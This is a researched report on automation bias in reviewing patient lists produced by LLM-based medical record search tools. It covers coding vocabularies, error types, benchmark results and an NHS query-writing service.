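# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI search results in the review of medical records

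## How AI finds patients in medical records, and what automation bias is

An electronic health record is a patient's digital medical record. Hospitals, general practices and research teams search these records to answer a question about one patient or to assemble a patient cohort, the group of patients whose records match a description such as "adults with type 2 diabetes taking semaglutide". Staff have traditionally done this by reading charts or writing database queries. Many now give part of the work to a large language model (LLM) and then review its output. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can interpret a question and write an answer or a database query.

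Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it oneself, even when evidence against it is available. A reviewer who accepts a wrong search result may invite the wrong person to a clinical trial, or leave a patient off the list for a drug safety warning. Most research on whether people notice when the AI is wrong has studied people checking one chart, prescription or image at a time, and very little has studied people checking a whole list of patients.

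### What a record contains

Part of a medical record is coded. Staff pick diagnoses, drugs and test results from a fixed vocabulary, and each term has a number that a computer can match. The rest is free text, such as consultation notes, clinic letters and discharge summaries.

In England, the vocabulary for coded entries is SNOMED CT, which all NHS providers must use. *Clinical coding* (2023), NHS England's guide for general practices, explains its three components. A concept is a clinical meaning with its own number. Descriptions are the different ways of wording a concept. For example, "heart attack", "cardiac infarction" and "myocardial infarction" all refer to concept 22298006. Relationships connect concepts to one another. Bacterial pneumonia, for example, is a child of both infective pneumonia and bacterial lower respiratory infection, and a search for either parent can return it along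 with that parent's other children.

Free text can change the meaning of a code in a medical record, but a query matches only the code. NHS England gives an example of dangerous practice in which a user enters the code for type 2 diabetes and then types a comment that alters its meaning. Someone who opens the chart sees both, but the patient still appears in every search for people with type 2 diabetes.

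NHS England lists SNOMED CT as a terminology and ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, as a classification. Clinicians use a terminology to record what they mean in as much detail as they like, while a classification sorts every case into one of a fixed set of categories, which suits national statistics and hospital billing. Some countries issue their own editions of ICD-10, such as ICD-10-CM in the United States and ICD-10-GM in Germany.

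A researcher who wants to run one search across several hospitals therefore has to deal with several code systems. The usual remedy is the OMOP common data model, a standard layout for research databases developed by an international network called OHDSI. It includes tables that translate local codes into a single standard concept. Ostropolets, who leads the chapter on vocabularies in OHDSI's handbook, gives the example of atrial fibrillation. Its codes in ICD-9-CM, the older British Read system and two other vocabularies all map to one SNOMED concept, so an analyst only needs to search for that concept.

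Translating codes into standard concepts can lose detail. InterHop, a French association that develops open-source health software, gives the example of the ICD-10 code E11.9, which means type 2 diabetes without complications. OMOP maps it to the standard concept "type 2 diabetes mellitus". The database keeps the original code in a separate field, but a query on the standard concept alone cannot distinguish patients with complications from those without.

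Any search on codes also needs a concept set, a list of the medical codes for one clinical idea, such as type 2 diabetes. People disagree about which codes belong in these lists, and a wrong or incomplete list produces the wrong set of patients.

People in several roles search medical records. Clinicians mostly search the chart of a patient they are treating. Practice managers search for groups of patients, such as those with a long-term condition who need a review, those on a medicine that a pharmacist wants to change, and those who still count against a target in the Quality and Outcomes Framework, the scheme that pays English practices for meeting standards of care. Analysts write queries for audits and research. Coders turn hospital notes into codes and look for entries that are missing or wrong. Research coordinators do prescreening, which means reading records to find patients who may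 qualify for a clinical trial, before anyone contacts them.

The amount of checking that is practical differs greatly between these jobs. A trial coordinator will normally open a candidate's chart anyway, because the trial requires it. A practice manager with a list of 1,900 names is unlikely to open every chart, and may not have the clinical training to judge borderline cases.

### Three kinds of AI tool

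**Query-writing tools** turn a question into a database query. If the request is "adults with type 2 diabetes taking semaglutide", the LLM first splits it into three criteria: age 18 or over, a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and a prescription for semaglutide. It then matches words or phrases to the right medical codes or concept set, which is called concept mapping. Ordinary words also need definitions, since "taking" could mean a prescription at any time or one within the last three months. The LLM then combines the criteria into a query using AND, NOT and date limits, and the database runs it and returns a count or a list.

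The database then returns exactly the patients who match the query, so if the underlying records are sound, any mistake comes from the translation into a query. One wrong code can add or drop hundreds of patients, and the resulting list looks as orderly as a correct one. The query also cannot find anything recorded only in free text, unless someone has already converted it into codes.

**Question-answering tools** retrieve passages from the record and use them to write an answer. The software cuts the notes into short passages and computes a string of numbers for each, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a clinician asks whether a patient has ever reacted to penicillin, the software converts the question to numbers in the same way, finds the few passages closest to it, and passes them with the question to the LLM, which writes the answer. Some products link statements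 in the answer to the passages that should support them.

Such a tool can fail at either step. If the LLM misstates a passage, a reader who opens the passage can see the discrepancy. If the retrieval step missed the relevant note, the tool may report that the record shows no reaction to penicillin, with no passage to open. To catch the error, the reader would have to search the chart themselves, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

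**Chart-screening tools** check each patient's chart against a list of criteria. A research team rewrites a trial's entry requirements as questions about the patient, such as whether the last heart scan showed reduced pumping function. The LLM receives each patient's notes, or excerpts from them, and outputs "met", "not met" or "unclear" for each criterion, often with a short reason. A simple rule combines these outputs to separate likely candidates from the other patients. Staff then open the candidates' charts.

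Chart-screening tools can use free text that a query cannot reach, but the model must run at least once per patient. Many of their mistakes affect a single patient, such as a misread letter or an overlooked date, although a badly worded criterion will cause errors across the whole database. Hospitals also combine the methods, first using a query to narrow the database to a few thousand people and then running a chart-screening model on those patients' records.

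### Measuring a search: precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 2,000 patients in a database truly qualify for a cohort. A search returns 1,900 patients, of whom 1,600 are right.

Precision is the share of retrieved patients who belong in the cohort: 1,600 out of 1,900, or 84%. Recall is the share of patients who belong in the cohort that the search retrieved: 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

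F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.842 × 0.80) ÷ (0.842 + 0.80) = 0.82

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a search cannot get a high F1 by returning every patient (perfect recall, very low precision) or only three certain cases (high precision, very low recall).

The list wrongly includes 300 patients and omits 400 who belong on it. If a reviewer checked every row without error, precision would rise to 100% and F1 to 0.89, but recall would stay at 80% because checking the list cannot find patients who are not on it.

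These scores measure the search before anyone has reviewed its results, so they do not show how well a person and the tool perform together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which the model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and those who could not scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial used written cases and did not involve searching records, and if anything its physicians used the model too little. But it shows that the combined result can differ greatly from the tool's own score.

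### Automation bias and its two errors

Research on automation bias began largely in aviation and industrial process control. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews the evidence with a focus on health care, where software that advises clinicians usually improves their performance but also introduces new errors. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) takes its distinction between two kinds of error from that review.

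A commission error is acting on wrong AI output, for example keeping a patient who does not belong on the list. An omission error is failing to act because the AI gave no prompt, for example never looking for a patient it left out. The person makes both kinds of error. In the example above, the 300 wrong rows are mistakes by the search, and each becomes a commission error only if the reviewer keeps it.

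Omission errors in record search are hard to resist because a name missing from a list gives nobody a reason to open the chart. *MDEF-AI*, a paper that proposes a framework for evaluating clinical AI, introduces the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as positive evidence that all is well. Without an alert, the clinician has nothing to judge and no decision to make. The paper offers this as a theory about warning systems and has not tested it on patient lists, but the two cases are closely similar.

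A related term, automation complacency, means poor monitoring of an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) linked it to situations in which several tasks compete for a person's attention. Researchers disagree about whether complacency differs from automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025) use the two terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies.

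### How researchers detect it

People also make mistakes without AI, so researchers cannot measure automation bias by counting mistakes alone. They need cases with known answers, AI output they know is wrong, and a comparison with the same task done without AI.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe from a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. In every case, one medicine was dangerous for that patient and the others were safe. The prescribing software gave correct alerts for some cases and no alerts for others, and the students knew when it was giving none. In the remaining cases, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students could then make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine because no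 alert appeared, and a commission error by dropping the safe medicine because of the false alarm.

| Alerts | Cases in which students missed the dangerous medicine | Cases in which students dropped the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The top row is the baseline for the others. Without software, students missed the dangerous medicine in about half of the cases, so the wrong alerts account for roughly 29 percentage points of the 77.8% miss rate, and ordinary lack of knowledge accounts for the rest. For the safe medicine, the gap is about 57 points, nearly all of it due to the false alarm. Correct alerts prevented most of the mistakes, which is why hospitals want such software.

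The students had a standard drug reference built into the software, and Lyell and colleagues had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. The software logged what they opened, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses those logs. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine when the software gave wrong alerts than when it gave none. In cases where they opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when there were no alerts, 18% when the alerts were correct and 27% when they were wrong. Students who checked less also made more errors, but the evidence that checking less caused the errors is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to check more or less.

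Among students who looked up the medicine behind a false alarm, 45.9% still dropped the medicine, even though the text in front of them contradicted the alert. A log showing that a reviewer clicked on a source is therefore poor proof that the reviewer took in its contents.

An easier method is to ask people how much they check. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to draft clinical documents. These users reported checking an average of 70% of the drafts line by line. Those who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported checking less, and 64% of the group had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of drafts checked is probably lower than 70%.

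None of this evidence concerns patient lists. To measure commission errors on a list, researchers would need to know which rows are wrong and count how many remain after review, ideally comparing the result with that of a group that built the same list without AI. Omission errors take more work to measure, because someone has to read the records of patients the tool left out and determine which of them qualified.

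### Verification complexity

Verification complexity, the effort needed to check that an output is right, is one influential explanation for why people check less in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care. They found automation bias also in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones with output that was hard to verify, although many researchers had believed that it arises only when people do several tasks at once. Few of the studies, however, had tested the size of the bias against a control condition.

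The explanation is plausible. When checking takes a lot of effort, people do less of it and rely on trust instead. Romeo and Conti note that higher accuracy also strengthens users' trust, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that hospitals buy AI tools to save clinicians' time, but a clinician who verifies everything loses much of the time saved.

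The prescribing experiment fits this account only in part. Lyell and colleagues made some of their cases much more complicated, with 17 pieces of information to weigh instead of six, and the students made no more errors of either kind. This may be because a false alarm concerns one medicine, and looking up one medicine takes about as long in a complicated case as in an easy one. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports, from a separate analysis, that students who missed the dangerous medicine had also experienced lower mental load than those who caught it. That looks more like not trying than like being overwhelmed.

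In record search, the amount of work needed to check a particular output matters most, and it varies a great deal. A statement with a source link takes seconds to check, if the link leads to the right passage. Checking that a record does *not* mention something means reading the record. An analyst can look through the codes in a query in a few minutes and spot one that does not belong. A practice manager who cannot read the query can only look at the rows it returns.

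Missing patients are even harder to detect. In the example of 1,900 retrieved patients, a reviewer who opens 50 charts at random from the list can expect to find about eight patients who do not belong, enough to show that something is wrong. If the whole database holds 100,000 people, the 400 missing patients are among the 98,100 who are not on the list, or about one in every 245. A reviewer who opens 50 of those charts will most likely find none. A better approach is to look where missing patients are likely to be, for instance among people who have blood-sugar results in the diabetic range but no diabetes code. However, a reviewer has to suspect that the first search was incomplete to run this second one.

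## How misread medical terms produce the wrong group of patients

Record-search software returned the wrong patients because of wording long before LLMs. In 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a contest in which 29 research groups searched the notes of 17,199 hospital visits for 35 kinds of patient, such as people with hearing loss. Physicians judged whether the returned visits matched. *Barriers to Retrieving Patient Information from Electronic Health Record Data* (2012), by Edinger, Cohen and colleagues, examined the worst failures. For each kind of patient, the researchers selected about five wrong visits that many systems had ranked high and about five right ones that most systems had ranked low. One of the researchers then read the notes of all 359 visits to find out why the systems had misranked them.

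The systems returned most of the wrong visits because the notes used the search words to describe something else. For example, a search for minimally invasive abdominal surgery returned patients who had minimally invasive surgery on other parts of the body. The systems most often missed the right visits because the notes used a different word for the same thing. The reader had no access to the queries and recorded only one plausible reason per visit, so these causes are informed guesses.

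A current LLM should handle synonyms better than the software of 2011 did. But a query-writing tool still has to turn every word into codes, and many of the same confusions recur at that step.

### Kinds of terminology error

An abbreviation can have several meanings. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a mapping tool that receives "CP", infers from the context that it means chest pain, and looks up the code. On a children's ward, "CP" may well mean cerebral palsy, and a tool that picks the wrong meaning will still find a valid code for that meaning.

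A condition or drug can also have several names. In the 2011 contest, searches for hearing loss tended to miss patients whose notes mentioned deafness or hearing aids. With medicines, the usual problem is that a drug has both a brand name and a generic name. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about Lopressor when the database lists the drug as metoprolol tartrate. A query for the brand name finds no patients, even if many take the drug.

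Hospitals also record information in different ways. Lee, Chay and colleagues worked with two public databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV. eICU stores a prescription as a single piece of text, such as "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", while MIMIC-IV has separate columns for the drug, the amount and the unit. A query for rows where the drug is exactly "clopidogrel" works in MIMIC-IV but returns no patients in eICU. Even "emergency patients" is unclear, since it could mean people whose admission was urgent or people who came in through the emergency room.

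A concept set is too narrow if it contains a general code without the more specific codes beneath it, because the search then misses every patient whose doctor chose a specific one. A set that is too broad brings in patients with related conditions. In 2011, searches for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, often returned patients with invasive cancer.

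The right term can also appear in the wrong context. A search for hearing loss can match "Patient denies hearing loss," and Edinger and colleagues traced 19 of their 359 visits to negations of this kind. A search for breast cancer patients can return someone whose note says only that their mother had the disease. Searches for patients who had received diabetes education returned some whose notes said only that staff were going to arrange it.

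Coded entries avoid some of these problems because doctors rarely enter a code for a disease the patient does not have. But coding vocabularies also contain codes for family history, exposure and suspected disease, and a tool can pick one of those by mistake.

### GPT-4 mapped fewer than half of the terms correctly

In *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* (2025), Lee, Jang and colleagues at Asan Medical Center in Seoul tested concept mapping on real trial criteria. Their tool converts trial eligibility criteria into queries on an OMOP database. It splits the text into separate criteria, drops those that can't be checked in a database, such as informed consent, and shortens the rest. GPT-4 then extracts the clinical terms, maps them to standard concepts and writes the query in SQL.

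In a test of the mapping, GPT-4 chose the right concept for 48.5% of 357 clinical terms from 30 trials in breast cancer, diabetes and cardiovascular disease. USAGI, an older tool that mainly compares spellings, was right for 32.0%. For example, USAGI mapped "human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)" to a code for contact with HIV, while GPT-4 correctly chose HIV infection. GPT-4 did best on drugs, with 16 of 22 right (72.7%), and worst on measurements such as laboratory tests, with 31 of 81 right (38.3%).

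GPT-4 correctly coded 61 of the terms that USAGI got wrong, and the totals imply that USAGI correctly coded only two that GPT-4 got wrong. Both tools were wrong on the other 182 terms that USAGI missed, so an analyst who ran both and always picked the better suggestion would still have had the wrong code for just over half of the terms. The real figure may be worse, because the two experts who decided on the right answers saw both tools' suggestions first, and accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than replacing it.

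### 760 attempts to write a query

In a larger experiment, Lee, Jang and colleagues gave eight LLMs the criteria of 19 trials, using five styles of instruction with each, for a total of 760 attempts. The LLMs wrote queries for SynPUF, a synthetic set of US Medicare insurance claims. A program checked the codes in each query and found what the paper calls a hallucination in 32.7% of the attempts. The team sorted 235 of these into types.

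| Type of error | Share of the 235 |
|---|---|
| Code of the wrong kind, such as a diagnosis where the query needs a drug | 34.2% |
| Placeholder instead of a code | 28.7% |
| Error in the query's syntax or table structure | 26.7% |
| Code that does not exist | 8.3% |
| Ordinary words instead of a code number | 2.1% |

The 32.7% rate is a poor estimate of how often such queries would return the wrong patients. One style of prompt had the models insert a placeholder whenever they were unsure of a code, and the program counted the placeholder as a hallucination. An analyst can see a placeholder and fill it in, so it does much less harm than a wrong code. But the program only checked that each code existed in the database and was of the right kind, so a valid code for the wrong disease would have passed. SynPUF also contains only about 27,000 of the more than two million OMOP concepts, so the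 rate could be quite different in a hospital's own database.

Rates ranged from 21.1% for Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, to 49.5% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Phi-3, an even smaller model, fell below this range at 1.1%, but only because it failed to write any query in 83% of its attempts.

The paper's reported rates of usable queries, 75.8% for Llama 3 8B and 45.3% for GPT-4, do not match its own formula, which multiplies the share of attempts that gave valid SQL by the share without hallucinations. That formula gives about 70% for Llama, 65% for GPT-4 and 71% for GPT-3.5, so it would be unwise to choose a model based on the reported rates.

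The plain request had a lower average hallucination rate (13.8%) than any of the more elaborate instructions, and step-by-step guidance had the highest (40.8%). Instructions that stressed accuracy also produced fewer usable queries than the plain request. But the results varied so much between models that the overall effect of instruction style could have been due to chance.

All eight models are old or small by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The experiment also tested the software without anyone reviewing its output.

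### The same tool found most patients with one condition and none with another

Lee, Jang and colleagues also ran some of the GPT-4 queries on their hospital's real database of almost five million patients. They compared the results with cohorts built from concept sets validated by the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, a large American research network. Only four criteria had a suitable reference set.

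The comparison used two measures. The Jaccard index divides the number of patients on both lists by the number on at least one list, so identical lists score 1. The overlap coefficient divides the number on both lists by the length of the shorter list, so it is 1 whenever the longer list contains every patient on the shorter one.

| Criterion | Jaccard index | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.81 | 1.0 |
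| Uncontrolled hypertension | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Pregnancy | 0 | 0 |

The type 2 diabetes result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on checking the list, because a reviewer could open every chart on it and find nothing wrong. According to the paper, every patient the query returned was also in the reference cohort (perfect precision), but the query found only about 3% of that cohort (recall). The paper suggests that this probably happened because the query left out many of the specific codes beneath the general one.

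For uncontrolled hypertension, the two measures together imply that one list was about twice as long as the other and included just under half of the shorter one. This criterion is hard to define because it depends on blood pressure readings as well as diagnosis codes.

The pregnancy query matched none of the patients in the reference cohort. The paper explains this only tentatively, and its discussion section contradicts its results. In the discussion, the complete failure involves a haemoglobin criterion and a missed unit conversion rather than pregnancy, and the diabetes figure is 0.04. The experiment is good evidence that such failures happen, but this inconsistency and the use of only four criteria make it poor evidence of how often or why they do.

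A failure like this can also leave patients on a list who should have been removed. Many drug trials exclude pregnant women. The Seoul tool handles an exclusion by finding the patients who meet it and removing them from the list. If the pregnancy query finds none of the pregnant patients, they all stay on the list as candidates for the trial.

### Why a wrong query runs without an error message

A database rejects a query it cannot run, such as one with a misspelt command or a table that does not exist, but it cannot detect when a valid query differs from what the user meant. If the query contains the code for chest pain, the database returns patients with chest pain, even if the user wanted patients with cerebral palsy. If the query looks for a diagnosis code in the table of drugs, the database returns a valid but empty result.

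Expert ratings of the Seoul queries show the same gap. Two experts scored queries for seven trials on a scale from 1 to 4. The queries averaged 3.99 for syntax and 3.89 for correct use of the database's structure, but 3.19 for matching the meaning of the criteria. The LLM rated the same queries 3.53 for meaning, so relying on its ratings would have overstated how well the queries matched the criteria.

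Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2025), of the drug company Bayer, measured the gap on whole cohorts in *Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records*. They built EpiCohoKB, a set of 104 cohort definitions with matching queries, which they tested on a large US insurance claims database. Without any examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote valid SQL every time, but its average F1 score was only 0.58. Part of the loss came from queries that returned no patients, which score zero and which a user would probably notice. Without those queries, the average F1 was still only about 0.74.

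Results improved when the tool retrieved similar questions and cohort definitions, with their queries, and gave them to the model as examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score, an F1 of 0.75, with precision of 77% and recall of 80%. An LLM drafted the reference queries and people reviewed them, so the score partly measures agreement with another model's interpretation of the criteria.

Small ambiguities in ordinary language can also cause silent errors. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Curation of EHR Dataset via Large Language Models under Environmental Constraints*, analysed the failures of a query tool called CELEC. In 27% of these failures, the question asked for the top few items. The reference answer included every item tied for last place, while CELEC cut the list at the exact number requested. Both readings are reasonable, and neither query triggers a warning.

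### Results with newer models

CLINSQL tests more recent models on harder questions. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL*, wrote its 633 questions for MIMIC-IV, each requiring the model to define a cohort and calculate something about it. One question is how many women on Medicare aged 76 to 86 who arrived from another hospital with a heart attack returned to hospital within 30 days. The answers are statistics, so the benchmark does not compare patient lists name by name.

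Each model gets an execution score, which measures whether the results are plausible and close to the reference, and an SQL score, which measures whether the query contains the right logic. GPT-5 did the marking, and its pass-or-fail decisions agreed with those of two human markers about 90% of the time.

| Model | Execution score | SQL score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.7% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% | 47.3% |
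| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.2% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 68.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 47.5% |

GPT-5-mini had the best execution score of the 22 models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best SQL score. Shen and colleagues inspected 40 results in which the two scores differed by at least 20 points, and the execution score was higher in about 95% of them. Typically, the query had left out an exclusion or part of a time limit, but the final statistic was still close to the correct value. Such errors may not matter to an analyst who only wants an average, but someone using the query to contact patients would send letters to the wrong people.

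Shen and colleagues also examined 60 cases from GPT-5-mini. The most common problem, at 54%, was defining the cohort. The model tended to replace a specific list of codes with a keyword search or to loosen the links between tables. Either change let in extra patients.

Many tools, including those tested on CLINSQL, send the database's error message back to the model so that it can try again. In CLINSQL's questions about laboratory results, only 41% of GPT-5-mini's first queries ran, but 92% ran after up to two corrections. This process only fixes errors that produce a message, so a query that runs but selects the wrong patients goes uncorrected, and the user sees no sign of a problem.

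These models date from 2025, and later ones may well score higher. But the 2025 models are much stronger than most of those in the Seoul experiment, and choosing the right patients was still their main difficulty.

### Looking codes up instead of recalling them

The simplest safeguard is to make the model look up each code in the official vocabulary. Ahn and colleagues tested this on 48 medication terms, using the same instructions with and without access to the vocabulary. Without access, about 10% of the codes did not exist, and the rest belonged to a different concept from the one named in the output. With access, all 48 codes were valid and matched their names.

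Looking up codes keeps the tool from inventing them, but the tool can still misread a term and choose a valid code that is wrong. In a second test, with 150 terms for measurements, procedures and medicines, it again found a valid code every time. Evaluators scored its choices for 142 of those terms and judged 8.5% completely wrong.

A further step is to give the model an approved list of codes. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini clinically validated code filters for each question, along with the columns the answer should contain. Its execution score rose from 75.6% to 85.9% on questions of medium difficulty and from 69.8% to 77.0% on hard ones. The improvement is unsurprising because the hints supplied part of the answer, but a hospital could provide similar hints for its common conditions by keeping a library of clinician-checked concept sets for the tool to choose from.

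### Declining to answer when unsure

A tool could also decline to produce a list when it cannot answer the question correctly. EHRSQL-2024, a public contest, included questions that could not be answered from the database. According to Xiong and colleagues, the contest's main score gives entries a point for each answerable question they answer correctly and each unanswerable question they decline. The leading entry, from LG AI Research and the Korean university KAIST, scored 88.2%.

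A wrong answer and a needless refusal both get zero under that score. In a hospital, a needless refusal wastes a little time, but a wrong list of patients may go unnoticed. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a tool declines to answer when it should. CELEC's result of 81% does not show whether it does, because Xiong and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions before testing it.

Unanswerable questions are easier for a search tool to handle than ambiguous ones. A request for patients with a certain mutation should fail if the database holds no genetic data. But if the user types "CP", the database can return results for each possible meaning, so the tool has to detect that the intended meaning is unclear.

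### Asking the user to clarify

When a request is ambiguous, the search tool should ask the user to clarify it. Lee, Chay and colleagues built EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark of 366 tasks, to test this. A second LLM plays the user and deliberately starts with a vague request. The tool can ask questions, check which terms the database contains, search the web, and then run a query. The benchmark runs every task five times because a tool that gets a question right once may get it wrong the next time.

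In the simpler tasks, the user adds details step by step. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded in 81.3% of attempts, but in all five attempts on only 57.7% of the tasks. In the harder tasks, the user changes course depending on what the tool finds, for instance by switching to a drug's generic name when a search for its brand name finds no patients. There, o4-mini succeeded in 35.8% of attempts, and in all five on 7.5% of the tasks. GPT-4o had the highest share of harder tasks with success in all five attempts, at 11.2%.

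The experiment did not test the tool without its questions, so it cannot show how much they helped. The simulated user also had an exact definition of the patients to find. But a practice manager who asks for "patients with uncontrolled blood pressure" may have no threshold in mind, and might accept whatever the tool proposes.

A tool can also settle the ambiguity itself and write down its assumptions. Nguyen, Riaz and colleagues (2026), in *MedSQLX*, describe a system that lists the unclear parts of a question, ranks possible meanings and picks the most plausible. It passed all 57 of its test cases, while an older method passed 49%. The test was small, and it checked whether the system handled particular inputs correctly, not whether a clinician would have agreed with its definitions.

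In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the system was asked whether a patient's potassium levels were "unusually volatile". It wrote a function that labels the levels volatile if their standard deviation exceeds 10% of their average. It flagged the time period as unclear, and the final query set no time limit, so it covers every potassium reading on file. A clinician could object to the 10% threshold or the missing time limit, but only after reading the system's assumptions or code. The researchers did not test whether users read either.

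The Bayer tool also shows how many patients remain after each criterion, which could in principle expose some silent errors. For example, if excluding pregnant patients removes nobody from a list of thousands of young women, something has clearly gone wrong. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi checked that the step-by-step counts roughly agreed with the cohort size from the single full query, but did not report whether the counts help people find mistakes.

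### Human experts make mapping errors too

To be judged fairly, these tools should be compared with people who do the same work, and on concept mapping the tool can do better. Ahn and colleagues' second test used 150 terms from a working research database in Texas, where human experts had already mapped them and found a valid code for 142. New evaluators judged 24.6% of the experts' mappings completely wrong, compared with 8.5% of the AI tool's. They rated 64.1% of the experts' mappings and 69.7% of the tool's as the best available.

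Only one evaluator scored each term, so the result depends heavily on individual judgement. The result still matters for anyone searching such a database, because a correct query will miss patients whose records are filed under the wrong concept.

People agree much more when the question is precise. For 50 CLINSQL questions, Shen and colleagues asked a second annotator to write a new query from the question and a description of the database. The new query gave the same results as the original for 46 questions and slightly different numbers for three. For the remaining question, the second annotator understood the wording differently and defined a clinically different cohort. CLINSQL's questions leave little room for disagreement because they state age ranges and time limits, and some include the diagnosis codes. Requests from busy staff are usually much vaguer.

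Reviewers can still disagree after reading the notes. Edinger and colleagues thought the physicians in the 2011 contest had misjudged almost 20% of the visits in their sample. The sample consisted of the most troublesome cases, so the physicians' overall error rate was probably much lower.

None of these comparisons had several experts build the same cohort from an ordinary, loosely worded request, which would be the fairest benchmark for an AI tool. The low overlap for uncontrolled hypertension in Seoul is therefore hard to interpret, since two human teams might also have produced quite different lists. But reasonable disagreement about definitions would not explain leaving out 97% of people with type 2 diabetes, or every pregnant patient.

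## An NHS service that turns plain questions into patient lists

NHS staff in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire have used a query-writing tool, ClinQueryAgent, on the records of real patients. It is a chat window inside eHealthScope, the data platform of the local integrated care board (the NHS body that plans health services for the area). The paper *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on the tool's beta test from June 2025 to February 2026, when 128 staff held 354 chats with it. The users came from 15 general practices with 148,319 patients. The area has 127 practices, according to Nottingham & Nottinghamshire ICB's *FOI 1071 GP Practice Software Usage Feb 25* (2025).

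Boyle and colleagues provide rare evidence on whole patient lists. They measured how well the tool wrote queries and whether users opened the results, but not whether users checked them.

The paper's conclusion describes all 128 users as clinicians, but its usage chart also includes managers, commissioners, analysts and software developers. Data and technology staff sent the most messages. Boyle and colleagues attribute this to analysts whose main job is to query such data. The heaviest users were therefore probably better at spotting a bad query than most practice staff would be.

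### From a question to a list

ClinQueryAgent is an agent, an LLM that can run other software and use the results to decide what to do next. The evaluation used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the LLM. If a user asks for patients with "dm2" who take Ozempic, the agent first works out what kind of output the user wants. eHealthScope can show a list of patients, a summary with a count, average age and sex, a chart of one variable, a comparison between areas, or a to-do list of patients who need action.

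ClinQueryAgent must then choose the right concepts from the 16,452 that the integrated care board has defined, and it cannot create new ones. Each concept is a named set of codes, sometimes with a time limit. The one for type 2 diabetes contains 163 codes, while "Semaglutide - last 3 months" contains 12 and covers only recent prescriptions.

The search tool returns every concept that contains the text the agent enters, so "diabetes" brings up 407 results. The main agent leaves this search to a sub-agent, a fresh run of the LLM that is given only the term it has to find. The sub-agent can try different wordings and look terms up in OHDSI's vocabularies, which connect brand names such as Ozempic to ingredients such as semaglutide. It returns a shortlist with a reason for each choice.

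The main agent joins the chosen concepts into a line of logic, "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide", which the user can read and ask to change. eHealthScope translates the logic into SQL, runs it on the records, and stores the matching patients. The user gets a link to the results within 15 seconds of asking, on average.

The LLM runs in the cloud, and a firewall keeps patient data away from it. It handles concept names and queries but never receives the list of patients. This protects privacy, but it also means that only the user can notice when a query finds no patients or far too many.

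Some users can check more than others. According to Nottingham & Nottinghamshire ICB's privacy notice *Population Health Management* (2025), only practices and clinicians can identify patients, and only their own. The board's staff see data without names or NHS numbers. A practice pharmacist can open the charts of people on a list, but an analyst at the board can check only the logic and the totals.

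### Accuracy on real requests

To measure accuracy, Boyle and colleagues reviewed the first 237 conversations and found 82 that opened with a clear request for a query. They wrote and ran their own query for each request and treated the patients it returned as the correct cohort. They also tested 39 questions adapted from Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's benchmark and a set of requests that used a drug's brand name.

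| Average F1 score | Main agent alone | With sub-agent | With sub-agent and vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests, asked separately | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Real requests, all in one chat | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Adapted benchmark, asked separately | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Adapted benchmark, all in one chat | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Brand names, asked separately | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

In an earlier preprint, Boyle and colleagues gave the same figures.

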